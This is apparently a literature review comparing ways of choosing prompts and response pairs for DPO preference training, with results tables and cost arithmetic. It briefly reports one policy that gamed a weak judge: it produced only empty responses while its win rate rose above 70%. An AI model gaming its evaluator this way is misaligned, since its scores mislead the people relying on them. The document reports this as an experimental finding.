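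That conclusion may reflect accuracy more than uncertainty. The main score in *RewardUQ* rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones, but it also rises with accuracy alone. By its formula, a model that is fully confident in every prediction would score 0.40 if it were right 80% of the time and 0.62 if right 90% of the time. A more accurate backbone can therefore raise the score a lot even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

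*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors for the uncertainty bounds that are all under 0.01, but these are also weak evidence. The measure penalizes bounds only for being too narrow, so a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would get a perfect result. The paper deliberately does not test whether better estimates lead to better policies.

### A positive result

*AERO* tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B with DPO. It compared routing prompts to the annotator by disagreement, measured as vote entropy, with routing them at random at the same average rate, and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Over three seeds, routing by disagreement had a higher average win rate against the starting model at every label budget, and it did better overall in each of the three paired runs.

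If the routing made no difference, three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. The annotator was also a reward model, which gives the same answer every time, whereas people are least consistent on close calls. The same reward model determined the win rates, so the comparison shows that routing helped the policy score well with the annotator using fewer labels. The random-routing comparison has no result from an outside judge.

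*AERO* tests how to allocate labels, not which prompts to keep. Prompts with low disagreement stay in training with labels from the ensemble, so the result doesn't support discarding them.

### The matched-control protocol

Afrin and Shihab come closer to the question of prompt selection. They describe this procedure for each round of DPO:

1. Sample at least two responses to every prompt from the current policy.
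2. Score them with several reward models, on a common scale fitted to separate data.
3. For each response, compute the variance between models, and average it over the prompt's responses.
4. Keep the prompts with the highest averages.
5. Label pairs of responses by the ensemble's mean score, replacing near-ties so that every version of the experiment trains on the same number of pairs.
6. Train with DPO.

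High-disagreement prompts may differ from random ones in many other ways, such as being longer or harder. The protocol therefore specifies several controls, but Afrin and Shihab ran only the comparison with random prompts.

| Comparison | Explanation it would test | Run? |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Any prompts would have done as well | Yes |
| Prompts and responses of matching length | The chosen texts are longer | No |
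| Prompts with matching initial scores | The chosen prompts are harder | No |
| Matching size of parameter updates | The chosen data cause larger training steps | No |
| Lowest score in place of the mean | The result depends on how the scores are combined | No |

Afrin and Shihab trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three rounds with each kind of selection, using three seeds. A reward model outside the ensemble scored the results on 120 prompts. The models trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average lead is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the data are consistent with a useful gain, no effect or a modest loss. Afrin and Shihab draw the same conclusion and call for a larger study. Seven or eight seeds would probably be enough to detect the lead if its true size and the variation between seeds match these estimates, but three seeds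 are too few to estimate either reliably.

Step 3 could hide a benefit even in a larger study, because it uses each response's raw score and so counts constant offsets between models as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab include a term for these offsets in their analysis and warn that putting the models on a common scale doesn't remove them. Centring each model's scores within the prompt would remove them.

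A more serious problem is that the labels come from the same ensemble whose disagreement selected the prompts, so training concentrates on the pairs that the ensemble is least able to label. The case for seeking out disagreement depends on labels that add knowledge the ensemble lacks. Testing it would require having people or a stronger judge label the selected pairs.

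## Does choosing prompts help more than choosing which responses to compare?

Choosing prompts probably doesn't help more than choosing which responses to compare. In the few studies that varied both, changing the response pairs usually made a bigger difference than changing the prompts, and some of the largest gains come from studies that kept the prompts fixed. But no one seems to have run an experiment that cleanly separates the two effects.

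### Why the two are hard to separate

When a prompt's highest- and lowest-reward responses form its training pair, the prompt's reward gap is also the pair's margin. The PVar experiments and the RIP tests both paired responses this way, so we can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the pair in either.

Switching to random pairs doesn't solve the problem. If one prompt's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, its random pairs also have twice the margin on average. An experimenter has to match the margins themselves. Suppose a reward model scores five responses to each of two prompts like this:

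| Prompt | Scores | Best versus worst | Margin of 2 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High spread | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 6 over 0 | 4 over 2 | 4 over 3 |
| Low spread | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 over 2 | 4 over 2 | 4 over 3 |

The last two columns make a two-by-two experiment. The experimenter trains a model on each of the four combinations, with equal numbers of prompts and several random seeds. Differences between the rows come from the prompts, and differences between the columns come from the margin. The chosen response scores 4 in all four cells, so its quality can't explain either difference, provided the reward model's scores are on the same scale for both prompts. Under best-versus-worst pairing, however, the two prompts differ in spread, margin and the quality of both responses.

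### Ordering by prompt and by pair

The closest experiment to this one reorders the training data instead of selecting from it. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) rates each UltraFeedback example on two scales. The prompt's rating is the standard deviation of perplexity (how surprising the text is to a fixed outside model) across ten sampled responses. The pair's rating is the difference between the scores GPT-4 gave the two responses.

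The two ratings correlate at only 0.12, so this design mostly avoids the confound. Li and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in stages, moving from prompts with low perplexity spread to prompts with high spread, from clear pairs to close ones, or both.

| Order of the stages | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| By prompt | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| By pair | 38.5 | 32.1 |
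| By both (best of four orders) | 41.2 | 35.1 |

Ordering by pair added 4.0 points on Arena-Hard, and ordering by prompt added 1.4. With a Qwen model and a different dataset, the gains were 3.7 and 1.3. These are averages over five seeds, so they are more reliable than most results on this subject.

The four ways of combining the two orderings average 39.9, which is 5.4 points above random order and exactly the sum of the gains from using each ordering alone. The last row shows only the best of the four, at 41.2, so its 6.7-point gain over random order is weak evidence that the orderings reinforce each other.

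The result has limited bearing on prompt selection. Every model trained on all the data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer drops prompts. Spread of perplexity also differs from spread of reward, because ten responses can vary a lot in wording and still be equally good. Ordinary DPO without stages scored 35.2 on Arena-Hard, so ordering by prompt beat it by only 0.7.

### Adding one change at a time

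At the end of their AIR study, He and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection more directly. They started from ordinary preference data and added their recommendations one at a time, always training on 14,000 pairs. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Change | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | 6.34 |
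| Score responses singly, not in pairs | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Use only pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Require the chosen response to score at least 8 | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Pair the policy's responses with other models' | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Use only low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The three changes to the pairs added 2.46 points between them, more than twice the gain from choosing prompts. But this compares three changes with one. Taken singly, the prompt filter added more than the margin rule or the mixing of sources, and less than the rule about the chosen response. (He and colleagues put the gain from that rule at 1.6 in their text, but it is 1.36 in their table.)

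The order of the steps also affects how much of the improvement is credited to each one. The prompt filter came last, so it could add only gains that the earlier changes had not already made. Requiring a chosen score of at least 8 and a margin of at most 3 already rules out any rejected response that scores below 5. Low-variance prompts also have few terrible responses, so if the filter had come first, it might have accounted for part of the 2.46 points. He et al. report only one of the 120 possible orders of the five changes.

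Because the prompt filter was the final step in AIR, every pair had a margin of 2 or 3 both before and after it, so a large change in margins can't explain the extra 1.07 points. This gain is therefore the best evidence in AIR that the spread of a prompt's scores matters apart from the margin of its pair.

The table still reports only one run per step. Arena-Hard has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, enough on its own to move the five-benchmark average by 0.4. The final gain was also uneven, with 2.1 points on Arena-Hard, 0.3 on Eurus and a loss of 0.1 on LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions. The table therefore supports the claim that both kinds of selection can help, but it doesn't show which helps more.

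Another difficulty is that a rule about pairs also selects prompts. If the rule requires a chosen response with a score of 8, a prompt whose responses score 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 supplies no pairs and drops out. Part of the 2.46 points may therefore come from removing prompts that no model answered well. Pair rules can also give some prompts extra weight. In the pipeline described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a prompt with several responses tied for the lowest score can supply two pairs, so it counts twice in training.

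The separate tests in AIR, each with 30,000 pairs, show much larger differences. On Arena-Hard, low-variance prompts led by 4.6 points, moderate margins beat wide ones by 11.8, and pairs with a high-scoring chosen response beat those with a low-scoring one by 17.1. The differences are larger for pair selection, but these tests all compare a good choice with a bad one. The gain over the default matters more to a developer, and the stepwise figures suggest that it is far smaller.

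### Selecting within a prompt or across prompts

The experiment of Yang and colleagues on implicit margins was also an early head-to-head comparison in iterative DPO. With eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, they selected pairs in two ways:

- *Within a prompt*, they took the pair with the smallest or largest margin among the 28 possible pairs, and chose the prompts at random.
- *Across prompts*, they took the first two responses to every prompt as its pair, ranked these pairs over the whole dataset, and kept those with the smallest or largest margins.

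The order was the same at both levels, with the smallest margins best and the largest worst. Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which level helps more.

The two methods produced similar contrasts in the data. From the smallest margins to the largest, the policy's agreement with the annotator rose by 8.1 percentage points with selection within prompts and by 6.7 with selection across prompts. The first method therefore separated uncertain pairs from confident ones slightly better.

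The two levels of selection differ more in how their effects change as the number of labels grows. With 20,000 labels, selection across prompts cannot help, because every prompt's single pair is in the training set. Selection within prompts still has 28 pairs to choose from for each prompt, and it kept its advantage at every training size. A developer who labels every prompt once can therefore still gain from choosing which pair to label.

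When Yang and colleagues selected across prompts, they found that more data can hurt. The model trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got clearly worse when they added the remaining 5,000, which had the largest margins. The model trained on the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins clearly improved when they added the 5,000 with the smallest.

However, this is only a rough test of choosing prompts by spread. It ranks each prompt by the margin between one random pair of responses, so a prompt with a wide spread gets a small margin whenever those two happen to have similar rewards. A ranking based on all eight responses would be much less noisy and might show a larger effect. The test also uses implicit margins rather than gaps between a reward model's scores.

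The method that Qi and colleagues recommend has the same ambiguity. It selects existing pairs across a dataset by implicit margin, so when a prompt has only one pair, dropping that pair also drops the prompt.

Yang and colleagues then selected both prompts and response pairs over three rounds. In each round, they took 10,000 new prompts, found the smallest-margin pair for each, and labelled the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins overall. The model improved in every round. A model trained on random pairs from random prompts improved for one or two rounds and then got worse. Because the successful method changed how both pairs and prompts were chosen, this result doesn't show which change prevented the decline.

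They also compared the three-round model with one trained in a single round on all 30,000 prompts. The single-round model did worse, and they attribute the difference to selection across prompts. But the three-round model also trained on fresh responses from an improving policy, which often helps by itself.

Another test varied how many prompts each round used. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 13.5% when the rounds shrank from 15,000 prompts to 5,000, 13.1% when they stayed equal, and 12.1% when they grew. Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the prompts in early rounds. These differences only weakly support that advice, because the standard error of a win rate near 13% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions is about 1.2 points.

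### Different pairs from the same prompts

Other researchers have kept the prompts fixed and varied only the pairs of responses being compared. This rules out prompt selection as an explanation for any gain, but it can't measure the value of choosing prompts.

Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so the researchers trained one model per pair from each of four starting models, 84 in total.

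With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 48.2% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation *above* the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. The same model gave similar results with 400 responses per prompt:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate, length-controlled |
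|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 42.0 |
| Best | 2 below the mean | 49.1 |
| Best | 1 below the mean | 48.3 |
| Best | Mean | 48.2 |
| Best | 1 above the mean | 42.3 |
| Best | 2 above the mean | 28.4 |
| 2 above the mean | 2 below the mean | 50.7 |

The best of 400 normally distributed scores lies about three standard deviations above the mean, so the margin shrinks from about five standard deviations in the second row to three in the fourth. The win rate falls by less than a point between those rows. The widest margin, in the first row, does no better than a margin of about two standard deviations. The margin therefore hardly matters over much of its range, as long as the developer avoids near-ties and the very worst response.

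Training on pairs of the best and worst responses may have worked poorly because the policy learned to recognize unusually bad texts without getting much better at writing good ones. Xiao and colleagues' training curves suggest this, since the loss fell lowest on those pairs. Their own explanation is less simple. It puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, where a very large gap between the scores would leave little to learn. This can't be right as stated, because the DPO loss doesn't contain those scores.

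The default of pairing the best response with the worst is less harmful for a developer who samples only five responses. The worst of five is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, where the choice of rejected response hardly affects the win rate. Pairing the best of five with the worst of five gave a win rate of 45.2%. The best pairing in the table did 5.5 points better but needs 80 times as many responses.

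### Is it the margin or the chosen response?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. They collected responses from several models, used a reward model to rank five per prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of them. Each score is an average over three seeds.

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant prompts |
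|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where the untrained model scored 12.7. On the UltraFeedback prompts, using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, while using the second-worst instead of the best as the chosen one lowered it by 10.7. Both changes narrow the reward margin between the two responses, so the margin can't be the main cause of the larger loss.

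In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap between them from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and in a second dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. They also report larger gains from a wide gap, of 3.0 and 4.6 points, in comparisons they describe as holding the quality of the chosen responses constant. But the chosen responses in the wide-gap data scored higher, by 1.4 and 0.6 on the reward model's scale, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

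Their theory describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently. A response that appears more often as chosen than as rejected should become more likely, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

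If a response is rare among the chosen ones, the ratio of its chosen probability to its rejected probability can stay small whether the response is fairly common or very common among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues use this to explain why rejected responses matter less. But the formula depends on the ratio of the two distributions, so it doesn't generally favor one over the other. The experiments support their claim better than the theory does.

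The source of the responses probably matters too. Many of the best responses in these datasets come from models other than the policy, so the policy can learn by imitating them. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, with no rejected responses, reached 35.8%, almost the same as DPO with best-versus-worst pairs. When Xiao and colleagues used only the policy's own responses, choosing the rejected response badly could lower the score by 20 points.

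These results make it less likely that margins alone explain the gains from high-PVar prompts. Choosing those prompts instead of random ones raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points on average, while a much wider margin with the same chosen response added only 0.8 to 1.4 points in these results. The comparison is rough because the models and reward scales differ. High-PVar prompts may also help because the chosen response, the best of five, scores further above the policy's average when the scores are more spread out.

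### How much can pair selection gain?

The largest gains come from a pool of very different models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 models and compared nine ways of choosing two responses per prompt. A large language model then scored the responses, and the study used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset.

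Several of the methods use an ensemble of small reward models, which gives each response an estimated score and an uncertainty. The ensemble learns from each new batch of labels. The two methods that Melikidze and colleagues propose both look for a large difference in quality:

- *DRTS* draws a random score for each response from its estimated range and takes the highest as one member of the pair. It then draws again and takes the lowest as the other.
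- *DeltaUCB* takes the pair in which one response would beat the other most clearly if the uncertain scores turned out as favorably as possible.

The table shows how many points each method added to the starting model's scores. The middle column is the average gain across GSM8K (maths), IFEval (instruction following) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| How the pair is chosen | Three other benchmarks | AlpacaEval |
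|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Best versus worst of 30 | 5.2 | 28.9 |
| DRTS | 8.3 | 25.9 |
| DeltaUCB | 6.7 | 28.1 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 7.7 | 31.6 |

DRTS beat random pairs by 18.2 points on AlpacaEval and 4.7 on the other benchmarks. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB also did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that differences of 0.8 points or more are meaningful in their setup, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in the experiments on prompt spread, including RIP's 9.4 points, were all much smaller than DRTS's gain on AlpacaEval.

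These figures overstate the gains most developers could expect. The method in the last row labels every response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without evaluating either. It still had the highest AlpacaEval score, so much of the benefit may come from training the policy on responses from a much stronger model. Developers who sample only from the policy can't do this, and the gains of a few points that Xiao and colleagues found are a better guide for them.

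The second row also seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that uncertain pairs beat random ones. But they measured the policy's uncertainty about its own responses, whereas this method uses an outside ensemble's uncertainty about responses from 30 models. The policy can be uncertain about a pair whose responses differ greatly in quality, and Huang and colleagues found this combination most useful.

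Which pairs work best also depends on what the developer wants to train. On RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, always pairing the two Qwen models added 10.0 points, while random pairs added 27.8 and DeltaUCB added 33.9.

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other collections of up to 272,000 prompts, and their two methods again did better than choosing pairs at random. So the advantage of a good pair doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of prompts. They didn't select prompts within any collection, but they list that as future work.

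## Is choosing prompts worth its cost compared with taking them at random?

When people do the labelling, choosing prompts by spread adds little to the total cost, so even a modest improvement over random prompts would justify it. When an AI model does the labelling, the extra sampling can cost many times more than the labels, so the developer would usually do better to label more random prompts. It is less clear that selection improves results at all, because few experiments compare it with random choice at the same total cost, and none of them seems to choose DPO prompts by reward spread.

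### The price of a selected label

To find one prompt worth labelling, a developer also has to sample and score responses to the prompts that selection throws away. Let $L$ be the price of a label, $n$ the number of responses per prompt, $g$ the price of generating and scoring one response, and $k$ the share of prompts kept. Each labelled prompt then costs

$$L + \frac{n\,g}{k}$$

Sampling five responses per prompt and keeping 10% of the prompts takes 50 responses for every label. A random prompt needs only the two responses in its pair, so it costs about $L + 2g$.

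The table shows the calculation with invented prices of 0.1 cents per response, 50 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per AI label.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per random prompt | 50.2 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Cost per selected prompt | 55 cents | 5.1 cents |
| Selected cost ÷ random cost | 1.1 | 17 |
| Random pairs for 1,000 dollars | 1,992 | 333,333 |
| Selected pairs for 1,000 dollars | 1,818 | 19,608 |

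The label prices are close to real ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each human-annotated pair cost 10 to 70 cents. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that preference labels from GPT-4o cost 0.11 cents each, and cites a price of 67 cents for a human label.

Selection breaks even when a selected label is worth as many random labels as it costs. If it is worth $m$ of them, selection pays whenever the label price is above

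$$L = g\,\frac{n/k - 2m}{m - 1}$$

At the invented response price, if a selected label is worth 1.1 random ones, selecting prompts saves money when labels cost more than 48 cents each. That threshold falls to 9.4 cents if a selected label is worth 1.5 random ones, and to 4.6 cents if it is worth 2. With AI labels at 0.1 cents each, a selected label would have to be worth 17 random ones to break even.

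Selection costs less with a milder filter. If the developer keeps half of the prompts, each label requires ten responses, and a selected prompt with an AI label costs 3.7 times as much as a random one. The relative cost also falls if the developer would have sampled five responses per prompt anyway, to pair the best with the worst. Under the stricter filter, a selected prompt then costs 8.5 times as much as a random one with AI labels, and about 1.1 times as much with human labels. $L$ can include training costs, because the developer trains only on the selected prompts.

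This arithmetic assumes that extra random labels keep helping, which may not hold when labels are cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that training on synthetic preference data gives strong results cheaply, but adding more soon stops helping. Past that point, a well-chosen set may do better than any number of random labels. The PVar experiment with the top 10% of prompts might be such a case, but it had no random 10% for comparison.

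To choose pairs of responses, Melikidze and colleagues spent about 600 GPU hours generating 30 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, another 600 scoring them all, and 32 on the selection loop. In ordinary use, only the two selected responses need scoring, which would take about 40 hours and bring the total to about 670. Random pairs would take about 80 hours, because only two responses per prompt need to be generated and scored.

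A selected pair takes about eight times as much compute as a random one. But training on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs produced better models than training on 60,000 random ones, so each selected pair replaced at least six random pairs and perhaps twelve. Overall, the two approaches use roughly the same amount of compute. If people labelled the pairs at 50 cents each, needing 10,000 labels instead of 60,000 would save 25,000 dollars.

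### When the candidates already exist

If the responses already exist, $g$ is close to zero, so selection takes almost no extra compute and can in theory save a great many labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how to fit a reward model to existing pairs. They recommend labelling near-ties because the model can already predict which response wins in clear cases.

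Their illustration has $d$ comparisons that each depend on a separate parameter. One is a near-tie, with a reward difference of $\epsilon$, and the rest are clear. Their greedy method needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels, while a standard method that only reduces uncertainty needs $d/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, ignoring constants, the greedy method needs 200 labels and the standard method needs 10,000. Random choice would also need about 10,000, since it spreads labels evenly. Real comparisons share parameters, so a label on one pair also helps with others, and the greedy method should save fewer labels than in this example.

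Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They tested four ways of choosing which comments to label, with up to 530 labels and ten random seeds, and none was reliably better than random choice. Labelling the whole pool of about 25,000 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28 and produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The task differs from preference training, but it illustrates that when labels are cheap, selection has to beat labelling the whole pool.

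### The first recipe for DPO

What seems to be the first active-learning recipe for DPO comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Muldrew and colleagues choose prompts by the entropy of the policy and then pairs by the implicit reward margin. When the task was to summarize Reddit posts, one round went like this:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and sample eight responses to each to estimate the policy's entropy.
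2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and sample a pair of responses to each.
3. Keep the 128 pairs whose two responses differ most in implicit reward.
4. Ask GPT-4 which response in each pair is better.
5. Reset the model to its starting weights, train it with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, and go back to step 1.

The other task was to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment. The models had about 0.8 billion parameters, and each figure below is a percentage win rate averaged over nine seeds. GPT-4 judged the wins, comparing the film reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human ones.

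| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Reddit | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Choosing prompts by entropy did little by itself. It made no clear difference on film reviews and gained one or two points on Reddit, where the standard errors were as large as 1.7 points. Most of the improvement came from the margin, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

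On Reddit, choosing prompts by margin requires sampling 32 responses per label, and the entropy step adds 512 more. On film reviews, the margin alone requires about 63. There, 512 labels on prompts chosen by margin gave a win rate that random choice would reach with about 700, so a chosen label was worth about 1.4 random ones. At the invented price per response, choosing by margin on film reviews saves money if a label costs more than about 15 cents. Muldrew and colleagues assume throughout that labels are the main expense.

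They argue that the margin works because a wide implicit margin means a confident prediction, and a confident mistake produces a large DPO gradient. This doesn't fit the main experiments well, because step 5 resets the model before each round of training. All implicit rewards are then zero, and every pair starts with the same weight in the gradient. Implicit rewards are also zero in the first round, when the model is still identical to its reference, so the margin can't rank anything.

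The result also conflicts with experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which models trained on the pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than models trained on random pairs. The models, tasks and numbers of labels all differ, and nobody seems to have worked out which difference explains the conflict.

### Entropy measures variety in text

Entropy is not a measure of reward spread. The recipe estimates it from $N$ sampled responses as

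$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The formula for entropy does not include reward, so entropy is high when the policy could word its response in many ways, whether or not those responses differ in quality.

Suppose a chatbot is asked how to hack a computer, and it gives one fixed refusal half the time and one fixed set of working instructions the other half. The entropy is only 0.69, even though the rewards are about as spread out as they can be. A request for a poem about the sea can have an entropy above 100, because nearly every word adds some uncertainty, even if all the poems score about the same. Long responses also tend to have higher entropy, because the formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

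### Random is hard to beat

The most direct test of this method on newer models found no consistent benefit. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The active method chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the widest implicit margins. The alternative used the same number of labels but chose pairs at random.

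Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 served as judges. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, each averaged over three seeds, and active selection had the higher win rate in the other 10.

With GPT-5 judges, random choice won all six:

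| Prompts | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

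Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no benefit. With these judges it looks harmful, since the average deficit is 7.6 points. In two of the UltraFeedback rows, the model trained on actively selected prompts lost to its starting point slightly more often than it won.

The active method also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training instead of 9. The experiment matched the two methods on number of labels but not on time, so the extra time is a drawback in addition to the lower win rates. The added computation is still cheap compared with human labels. If a cycle labels one batch of 64 pairs, the extra time is 2.7 GPU-seconds per label, which costs about a fifth of a cent at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The lack of a gain is therefore a better reason to avoid the method than the extra time.

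Active selection did seem to have one advantage. Oh and colleagues also tested general ability on standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, because a policy can score well with a weak judge while getting worse at everything else. In one run with Gemma-2B, the policy ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs when the safety reward model Beaver was the judge, and 12.4 when the judge was a small DeBERTa model. With active selection, its average accuracy changed by +0.1 and −0.4 points, respectively.

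The results behind these averages varied a lot between seeds. The standard deviation for random pairs with Beaver was 15.9 points over three seeds, which is about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would give. Active selection didn't always prevent collapse either. On UltraFeedback with a Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost over nine points with both methods. Over all 27 comparisons, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six settings with random choice and in three with active selection. Active selection may therefore offer some protection, but collapses are too rare to compare the two methods reliably with only three seeds.

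Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, two datasets, and models of at most 7 billion parameters. They also didn't test the entropy and margin steps separately, so either could have caused the damage. The results of Yang and colleagues make the margin step a plausible cause.

This experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding measure of informativeness can do worse than random choice, so a new measure needs to be tested against a random baseline. It is only indirect evidence that reward spread would fail in the same way, because the experiment used no reward model to select prompts, and a prompt with high entropy may have no reward spread at all.

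### Tests that count the whole cost

The best measurements of compute use come from reinforcement learning on maths problems. Singh and colleagues count every token each method generates, including those in discarded responses, and also compare methods at equal training time. In these comparisons, DAPO's dynamic sampling, which generates responses and then discards prompts whose responses all received the same reward, finished 1.8 points below ordinary training.

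The paper's own filter avoids that computation by using a simple regression to predict success from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. This takes one pass through the network and generates no tokens. Runs with the filter took 9–14% longer. On the two models where it helped, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points at equal tokens, and 1.0 and 0.5 points at equal training time. It reached the final accuracy of ordinary training with 78% of the tokens.

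Changing the learning rate worked about as well as filtering prompts and took less computation. On one of these models, doubling the rate raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.9 points, matching the filter. On the other, a higher starting rate that decayed to zero brought ordinary training to within half a point of the filter. Someone who compares prompt selection with a poorly tuned baseline could easily attribute a gain to better prompts when it came from faster learning.

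Hu and colleagues also predict a prompt's usefulness before generating anything, but for an image generator. Measuring every prompt in their pool by sampling would have taken several times as much compute as the whole training run. They predicted usefulness from the prompt's text instead, and reached the final score of uniform sampling in about 44% of the training iterations, averaged over three seeds. Their measure of usefulness was the size of the gradient, so this too is only indirect evidence about reward spread.

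Predicting reward spread from a prompt's text would also make choosing prompts for preference data less expensive. A developer would sample two responses per label instead of 50, so almost any gain over random prompts would cover the cost, even with AI labels.
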